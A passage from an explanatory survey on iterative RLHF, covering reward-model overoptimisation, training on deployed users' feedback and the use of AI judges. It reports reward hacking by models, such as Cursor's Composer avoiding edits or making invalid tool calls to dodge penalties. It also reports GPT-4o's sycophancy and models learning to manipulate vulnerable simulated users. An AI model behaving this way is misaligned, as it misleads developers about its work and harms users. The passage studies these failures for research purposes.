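| Which reward model to use | The latest; an ensemble of all so far; one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference |
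| Where the policy starts | The original starting model; a point between the last round's start and finish; the last policy | Restarting was the most reliable, interpolation improved steadily but stayed behind, and continuing failed |

Keeping old comparisons matters partly because a restarted policy first produces answers like the starting model's, then answers like those of the policies from earlier rounds. A reward model fitted only to the newest comparisons is trained on few such answers.

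Keeping every comparison also gives later reward models more data. The fourth-round reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons and the first-round one on 1,000, which is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the number of labels rather than their freshness. The experiment didn't include a one-shot run with 4,000 comparisons, which would have settled this. The best evidence for freshness is the setting that used only the newest comparisons. Its reward models were always trained on 1,000, and it still avoided the collapse, but it was the only setting with just four seeds.

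Combining reward models probably added little because the older ones had not been trained on the latest policy's answers. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles did much better, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as keeping all the data. This was true whether they averaged the models' scores or took the lowest. However, an ensemble has to run every earlier reward model on every answer.

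Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then the answers had lost much of their variety, which leaves reinforcement learning little to choose between. The KL penalty didn't help either, because it measured the distance from where the round began. It held the policy close to its bad habits instead of pulling it back towards the starting model. Interpolation sets the policy's new parameters to

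new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous finish

where η is between 0 and 1. This undoes part of the damage, but it couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised most.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) supports both safer choices. Its policy did best when the reward model was trained on a mix of initial and newer preference data. To limit overfitting, the method doesn't continue training the previous round's models.

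### What restarting costs

A restart discards the previous round's policy training, so the new policy has to relearn whatever was good in it from a better reward model, and it can improve only as much as one round of training allows. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per run on a single processor. That is little compute, but the same repetition takes a lot of compute for a large model.

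*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover some of this loss, which Meta found while developing chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training starts again from Llama 3.1, but the examples the model first imitates include high-scoring answers to recent prompts, so good behaviour can carry over even though the old parameters are discarded. However, a reward model picks those examples, so some overrated answers probably carry over too.

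Asghari and colleagues' online system worked well without restarts, so continuing isn't always a mistake. Its small batches gave the policy little time to move into regions without labels, and it relied on the affirmative nudge to prevent collapse. Wolf and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 steps between corrections, so their warning applies mainly to long rounds.

### Why later rounds gain less

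Most of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried levelled off after about three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whichever options they chose.

The number of labels may explain much of the flattening. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much any policy can gain from M comparisons. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

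σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter simulated rater, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak reward grew roughly in line with √log M.

This growth slows quickly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, a second batch of 1,000 comparisons would raise it by 4.9%, a third by 2.6% and a fourth by 1.8%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how far to train, should grow with log M, so four times as many labels justify only about 1.4 extra nats. That figure is for an ideal policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

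However, the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Labelling in rounds breaks that assumption, because a trained policy's answers already reflect the earlier labels. Labelling in rounds might therefore beat this limit, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The content of the feedback matters as well as the amount. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used rubrics, or written lists of criteria, to reward a model's answers on health and finance. Models trained on the initial rubrics improved briefly, then declined fast. Revising the rubrics using several excellent, varied answers kept quality high for much longer, but only delayed overoptimisation.

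A developer can get part of the benefit of fresh labelling without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in several stages on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. The policy ended with a higher reward than under standard training, which stagnated. But reweighting can't supply information about answers that are missing from the data, so it should help least where the policy has moved furthest from those data.

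### Do these results apply to large models?

The policy's size may matter less than expected. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but overoptimised by about the same amount. Larger reward models did better both there and in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, so developers who use much larger ones today may see less overoptimisation.

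Wolf and colleagues' weak KL penalty probably also exaggerated the collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a penalty 50 times as strong, although the reward scales differ. They trained policies of one to two billion parameters on one-shot labels and judged them with two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in score reflected no real improvement, but true quality mostly levelled off instead of falling. With a normal penalty, overoptimisation may mainly waste training, which would leave less damage for fresh labels to prevent.

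The same problem occurred at a larger scale, with human labels, in Meta's chat characters. The policies and the main reward models had 70 billion parameters, and annotators compared new answers throughout the project's 15 versions. In version 12, the reward model scored the new answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. Activity among engaged users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign, and the next three versions improved again. Fresh labels in earlier rounds hadn't prevented the failure, and the remedy was to train less hard in each round. However, the project's goal was engagement, which isn't the same as quality.

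### Does one exploit just replace another?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that fresh labels can lag behind the policy indefinitely. The policy starts producing a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, raters give it low ratings, and retraining corrects the reward model's score. By then the policy has shifted to another kind that nobody has labelled.

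They produced such a failure in a simulation where the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples, and the policy stayed far from the best point. With 256 units per layer, the failure largely disappeared. Training the small network on the whole history of samples also brought the policy close to the best result, but training it on the latest 500 didn't reliably help. The failure therefore seems to depend on a reward model that is too simple to represent what people want, or that is no longer trained on old data and so can come to overrate the same answers again.

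Gauthier and colleagues' remedy uses the reward model's latest update to adjust the policy's reward. If the update lowered the scores of some answers, the reward model was probably overrating them, so the remedy reduces the reward for similar answers. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a simulated rater. An AI judge preferred the corrected model's answers on 242 questions and the ordinary model's on 201, with 374 ties. This is weak support for the remedy, and it doesn't show that the ordinary model had collapsed, because the test didn't compare it with the starting model.

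Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between score and true reward narrowed, which wouldn't have happened if every round had merely replaced one exploit with an equally effective one. But they didn't identify the exploits, so the remaining overoptimisation could still consist of new ones.

When developers correct one fault at a time, the policy can replace it with another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, retrained a reward model to change how much it valued particular features. Two of the edits reduced the reward for headings and raised it for closing summaries. The answers then became so long that 48% of them hit the length limit in one case and 30% in the other. These edits were made using artificial pairs that differed in a single feature. Raters comparing whole answers in a new round could have penalised the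 length too, but only after the policy had learned to write long answers.

Changing the reward model can also change the exploit. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Both were trained on preference data from the same pool and predicted held-out labels equally well. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about non-existent laws or towns, or the work of non-existent people, in at least 97% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama one did this much less often, but left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy.

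A developer can look for the next exploit before training starts. The method in the forecasting study scores the current policy's answers with both the old and the new reward model. For any feature f, such as length, the expected change is

change in f ≈ κ × Cov(f, new score − old score)

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt and κ depends on how long training lasts. If the new reward model mostly raises the scores of the longer answers, the policy will write longer ones. On three real upgrades of a reward model, this explained 66% of the change in the measured features. Forecasts of overall quality were less durable. They ranked the artificial edits well over the first 30 training steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed. A short trial run can therefore favour the wrong correction.

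Another option is to check some answers during training instead of waiting for the next round. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a random share of answers received the true reward, minus a penalty if the reward model had badly overrated them. With the same expected penalty per answer, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the win rate by about four points, while rare checks with heavy penalties barely beat no checks. Larger reward models did the checking, which kept the expense low. At the 20% rate, a run of 600 steps with 512 answers per step would need about 61,000 judgements, compared with the 4,000 comparisons Wolf and colleagues used over four rounds.

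## Can the users of a deployed product supply the feedback?

Frequent checks on a model are expensive if someone has to be paid for each judgement, but a deployed product gets reactions to its latest model anyway. A programmer keeps a suggested edit or undoes it, and someone chatting with an assistant presses thumbs up or asks again with some irritation. Researchers call such reactions *implicit feedback* when people give them while doing their own work.

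A hired rater sees two answers to the same prompt and knows that the choice will train a model. A user normally sees only one answer, so their reaction doesn't show whether another would have been better, and they may not know that it is used for training. The reaction can also have causes unrelated to the answer's quality. A programmer may delete a good edit because the plan changed, or keep a bad one because nobody has tested it yet. However, the developer gets a huge number of reactions to the current model on real tasks.

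### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

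0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15, so training pushes the model to show only suggestions with a chance above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mainly in fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

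### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands at a user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on live use:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
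3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

One cycle at Cursor takes about five hours, so Cursor could fit more than 30 cycles into a week. Anthropic's hired raters got a new snapshot roughly once a week in 2022.

The speed matters because of the method. Tab's training estimates the direction in which to change the policy as

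∇J = average of [∇ log π(a|s) · R(s, a)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The formula is correct only if the actions in the average come from the policy being trained. After each update, the developer therefore has to deploy the new version to collect on-policy data again. Tab's cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Composer's reactions are noisy, so each step needs a large batch, and Jackson and colleagues add that stale data would increase the risk of overoptimisation.

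Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 improved in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no underlying rates, numbers of users or margins of error. The faster responses may themselves have pleased users. A larger share of edits could also survive without any improvement in the code if the model attempted fewer difficult ones.

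### Two loopholes in the reward

Something close to that happened at one point. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so training favoured asking a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

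The other loophole involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

Both loopholes follow from the expected reward. If success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so the agent does better with any action that earns 0. Tab's reward is deliberately 0 when it shows nothing, because showing nothing is often the right choice for an autocomplete tool. An agent asked to do a job shouldn't be able to avoid a likely penalty so easily.

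### Would users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each exploit becomes in effect a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

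That argument depends mostly on the "if", and in both of Cursor's cases the reward did not capture what users wanted. Engineers noticed the clarifying questions because they were tracking how often the model made edits. The questions may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance had not been enough to correct the reward. Such behaviour can also be caught without live users. Composer's main training takes place in simulated coding sessions, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes monitoring there too. This monitoring caught the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, for example, and Cursor added further rewards when such habits appeared. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and again encountered unexpected reward hacking.

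Users can only object to what they can see. They notice within minutes if code won't run, but a security hole may stay in the codebase for years while the code counts as a success. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested an extreme case in which simulated customers saw their conversation with a small model but not the database it was supposed to change. A separate model, the reader, interpreted the customers' reactions correctly and picked the attempts to train on each night, but 80% of the attempts it picked were failures for which the customer had said thank you. In shopping tasks, where simulated users did know the outcome, a reader designed to ignore vague politeness kept four of five models close to the results of the best possible training for two weeks. By day 60 they were no better than models that judged themselves, apparently because there were too few clear verdicts.

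Cursor's argument is most convincing for short coding tasks with visible results. It may get weaker or stronger as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor currently gets most user reactions within an hour of an edit, and expects them to become rarer but more informative once users judge finished work.

### When users like the wrong thing

OpenAI had already seen users approve of a worse model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

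According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

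The checks before launch failed for a related reason. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured flattery. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had already helped train the model, so it was a poor check on whether the model was ready. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

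This case partly supports Cursor's argument, because wide use revealed within three days what the tests had missed. But people had to interpret what they saw, as the rating signal alone had suggested the opposite.

Meta measured the same tension more precisely. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a Meta AI message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained 70-billion-parameter policies on a mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

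| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase adds about 280 hearts per million messages, a small gain for a 16% drop in helpfulness. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. As a result, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. The heart model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, so Han and colleagues kept a separate safety reward.

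Average approval can hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that training models on the approval of simulated users reliably produced manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An A/B test that reports one average for all users would probably miss this.

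### Learning from corrections and complaints

A user's correction can show what the model should have written, while a heart or a rejected edit gives little information about what should change. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent that waits until a programmer has finished with a gap in the code, then takes whatever is there as the text the model should have suggested. One language model trims this text to a suitable length, and others filter it. Over five months of refining this process, the share of suggestions that internal users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the share was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the model trained on conventional data. Because the method treats the programmer's final version as correct, the model will also learn from quick workarounds.

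In conversation, the correction is usually a complaint. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a project at Meta, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were attempts to get a better answer that gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% were praise. The researchers had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in the light of the user's next message. The rewrite and the original then formed a comparison for DPO, along with a summary of that user's tastes. A second method used no follow-ups, and had a reward model rank 64 answers with the summary in view. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones:

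| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the first answer or the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% |
| General reward model | 47.9% |
| Reward model given the user's tastes | 51.3% |

So the follow-ups account for fewer than six of the 19.5 points that the guided rewrites gained. Ten people who each judged 50 answers preferred the guided model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained without follow-ups. The test may also understate how much a model can learn from complaints. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with Llama's, so some complaints were about faults that the new answers didn't have. And the data were fixed in advance, so no user reacted to the model being trained.

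The complaints needed heavy filtering, because without a reward model to discard poor rewrites, the gain on this test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. That helps to explain the mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which trained models to imitate rewritten answers. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of ten, but lowered its score on a harder test with longer questions from 28.0 to 23.4. Praise was no safer as a guide, since prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and some users were congratulating the model for breaking its safety rules.

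Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word it had already written:

advantage of word i = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ]

Here x is the conversation so far and o is the next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. If the objection cuts the probability of the first superfluous word from 40% to 5%, that word's advantage is log(0.125), or about −2.1, so training makes the word less likely. A message on a new topic should change the probabilities little, so it should have little effect on training. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a standard test of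 answer quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. A smaller model gained more on the first test but got slightly worse on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

### Do users know that they are teaching?

Under a clear agreement, WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models. Most of the research on deployed products covers consent briefly or not at all. Cursor's accounts of Tab and Composer cover the engineering but not consent, so they don't show what users had agreed to in the product's terms or settings. Even when users agree, the logs can contain things that aren't theirs to share, such as an employer's code. Tencent's system filters out passwords and personal information for this reason, and Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations can leak private details and amplify bias. Kongsilp studied training a small model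 on the user's own device, which would keep the conversations there.

Users might also give better feedback if they are told that the model will learn from it. Jin and colleagues expect that they would then explain what went wrong more often. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in test phase for people who want to comment on a model before its release. These volunteers would know that they are giving feedback, as hired raters do, but they would probably differ from ordinary users. Letting people withdraw consent later is harder. A company can delete someone's logs, but if it updates its model every few hours, that person's reactions have already influenced many versions of the model and the answers that other people reacted to next.

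## How well do AI judges and simulated raters stand in for people?

A program can compare thousands of answers an hour without breaks, and it raises no concerns about a rater's privacy. Researchers and developers use such programs for two purposes. In experiments, simulated raters replace people so that researchers can test a method many times at little cost. Their results only have to predict how well the method would work with people. An AI judge replaces people in real training, so the finished model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

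### Building a rater that makes mistakes

The usual simulated rater in robot experiments always picks the clip with the higher official reward, even when the two clips look identical to a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with more fallible raters. The program handles each query in four steps:

1. If neither clip reaches a minimum total reward, it skips the query, as a person might when both clips show nothing useful.
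2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it reports a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks clip A with probability σ( β Σₜ γ^(H−t) [rₜ(A) − rₜ(B)] ).
4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps in a clip. The constant β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how reliably the rater picks the better clip. The constant γ reduces the weight of earlier steps. With γ at 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the weight, which imitates a person who mostly remembers how the clip ended.

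Lee and colleagues tested one rater flaw at a time on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method coped with ties and skipped queries. On a four-legged robot, allowing ties or skips worked better than forcing a choice every time. Both methods often did poorly when the rater reversed 10% of its choices or chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

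These raters still differ from people in several ways. Their error rate is 10% whether a pair is obvious or close, and it doesn't rise with fatigue, so it is the same on the thousandth query as on the first. Their errors are also independent, so extra labels average them out. Apart from these errors and their short-sightedness, their preferences match the official reward exactly.

People may prefer behaviour that earns a lower official reward, because movement that scores well can look clumsy. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a trial with five volunteers in which most labellers did so on some pairs of clips, even though the screen displayed both reward totals. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed that raters also judge by what they think the machine can do. For example, someone who expects a robot to fall at the next step may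 mark down a fast, unsteady walk that another rater would accept.

Recent work still relies on simulated raters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses B-Pref's method to alter 16% or 28% of its simulated labels. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only perfect simulated labels.

### What changes with a real crowd

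In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the perfect simulated rater with about 2,000 people from 46 countries. For each task (standing, walking or running), a simulated two-legged robot had to learn from 1,000 labels spread over ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the official reward.

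| Task | After one round: people | After one round: simulated rater | After the last round: people | After the last round: simulated rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained from people's labels did better at the start, probably because people could call two clips equal. The simulated rater never reported a tie, since even two clips of random twitching differ slightly in total reward. The two kinds of policy then performed similarly until the last round of labels, after which the policies trained from the simulated rater's labels did better.

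Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy that is already near its goal. The crowd's walking robot, for instance, ended up running, with both feet off the ground. However, people agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, so the later pairs seem to have been easier to judge. The official reward was used both to generate the simulated labels and to score the policies, which favours the simulated rater wherever people wanted something different. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people judged poorly or preferred different behaviour.

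Researchers mostly use simulated raters to compare methods, so the main question is whether the method that does better with simulated raters also does better with people. It usually seems to. In a 16-person study on two simple balancing tasks, Muslimani and Taylor found that their method still beat PEBBLE when people gave the 40 or 48 comparisons. The method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) did better on average than its rivals with both human and simulated labels, but one rival did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones.

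Results on single tasks are less dependable. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching to human labels lowered the average score only slightly, from 78.6 to 75.5. Two datasets of a walking robot account for the whole drop, and on one of them the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The size of a gain can also change when people replace the program, as it did for Christiano and colleagues and for In-Context Preference Learning.

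Researchers have also tried to make people judge more like simulated raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training raters to judge a clip either by its total reward or by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Their labels then fitted the rule they had been taught significantly better. But labels from raters trained on total reward still led to comparatively poor reward functions, so labels that fit the assumed rule better aren't always more useful.

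### Putting the judge in the training loop

*Online AI feedback* is online labelling with a language model as the rater. Guo and colleagues tested it in 2024 with several DPO-style methods. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites their study as one of many that found online training significantly better than training on a fixed dataset.

Dong and colleagues wanted to give open-source developers, who usually can't afford human raters during training, a way to collect labels in rounds. They trained a reward model with eight billion parameters on public preference datasets and used it as a fixed judge. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The judge picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on those pairs.

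The resulting model had a win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts scores for answer length. Ordinary DPO reached 22.5%, and the starting model 10.2%. Dong and colleagues could raise the win rate to 44.8%, but the training this required evidently damaged other abilities, since performance on academic benchmarks dropped significantly. They therefore kept the model with the 31.3% win rate.

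Developers rarely disclose how much their commercial training relies on AI judges, but such judges are common in published research. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as widely used to generate preference data for training. Robotics researchers use them too. In *PRIMT*, large general-purpose models give the feedback that a person would otherwise supply.

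### How a fixed judge's bias grows

A fixed judge can score any number of new answers, but it adds no information about what people want beyond what it learned in its own training. Suppose it picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the longer answer a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If half of the answers were long before training, 98% are long afterwards.

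If the next round measures the KL penalty from this new policy, the odds multiply by 58 again. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but it pushes in the same direction every round. Human raters who prefer long answers would cause the same problem at first. But they could start choosing shorter ones once every answer had become tiresomely long, whereas a fixed judge keeps the same preference.

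Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, measured this effect over four rounds of 5,000 prompts. They began with a seven-billion-parameter policy and 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by AI judges. In one version, PairRM, a small fixed reward model, then judged the policy's answers. In another, the policy judged its own answers using the implicit reward in the DPO formula.

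| Policy | Judge during the four rounds | Average answer length, in characters | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO on the first 10,000 comparisons | – | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| Iterative DPO | Fixed reward model | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| Self-judging | The policy itself | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Self-judging with Kim and colleagues' correction | The policy itself | 1,187 | 15.2% |

Answers grew 21% longer with the fixed judge and 71% longer with self-judging. Win rates also rose, so the judges were useful but biased toward longer answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the fixed judge's scores barely helped, leaving answers at 1,689 characters.

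The correction keeps the mix of preferences steady. A classifier predicts which qualities matter for each prompt, such as conciseness or depth, and the system adds them to the policy's instructions. The classifier, too, exaggerated the majority preference, choosing "depth" for 82% of prompts compared with 65% in the original data. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted its predictions, which lowered the share to 61%.

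They also tested whether each policy still ranked harmless and honest answers above worse ones. With the correction, accuracy rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty, while both uncorrected versions got markedly worse. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test uses stored answers, and Tang and colleagues found that a policy can rank stored answers badly and still write better ones. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o to track which qualities the answers favoured, and no version received fresh human labels. The experiment therefore shows that the bias grew, but not how well people would have corrected it.

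### What the same money buys

One argument for AI judges is that they cost much less than people. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on a 2022 project. For an artificial comparison, one language model wrote a conversation with two possible answers and another judged the answers 32 times. This cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. So $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 artificial ones on helpfulness.

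Three models of seven to eight billion parameters were trained on human data and on artificial data. The artificial data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook it for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. On summaries, human data never caught up with artificial data.

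The AI judge that scored the trained models also agreed reasonably well with people. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with the annotators 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding by Harrison Lee and others, from 2023, that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for training a model to summarise.

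Human data can also be bad. One of Banerjee and colleagues' datasets based its preference labels on Reddit comment scores, which also reflect humour and visibility. Training on it made all three models worse.

An AI judge scored every trained model, so the finding that the artificial data were better may partly reflect preferences that language models share. The human check covered only 50 pairs per task, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and both annotators were among the study's authors. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because language models wrote the artificial conversations as well as judging them.

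Average agreement is also the wrong measure for a judge that will train a policy, because it doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Two judges can each match people 75% of the time, but if one makes scattered errors and the other always overrates confident answers, a policy will learn to exploit the second. Asking the same model 32 times doesn't remove this kind of bias. The votes on a helpfulness pair matched the model's own majority vote 92% of the time, which shows only that the judge was consistent.

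### Sending people the hard cases

Developers can combine human and artificial comparisons, but simply pooling them works badly. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human comparisons and the rest on artificial ones. For one model trained on summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for the best purely human data and 72% for the best artificial data.

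*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead asks people about the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. The judge, a language model, first labels every pair. A reward model trained on those labels mostly learns the patterns in the easy pairs, so it tends to disagree with the judge where the judge was wrong. For each pair, the system subtracts the rejected answer's reward from that of the answer the judge chose.

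Suppose the cut-off is 2. The system accepts labels with a gap above +2 and reverses those below −2 without human review, because they contradict the dominant pattern so strongly. People label pairs from −2 upwards, where the judge is least reliable. The system then retrains the reward model on the human labels and the accepted ones, and repeats the process.

On two public datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries, this approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. Policies trained on the resulting labels did better than those trained on only human labels. At $1.30 each, 100,000 human labels would cost $130,000, and 7% of them would cost $9,100.

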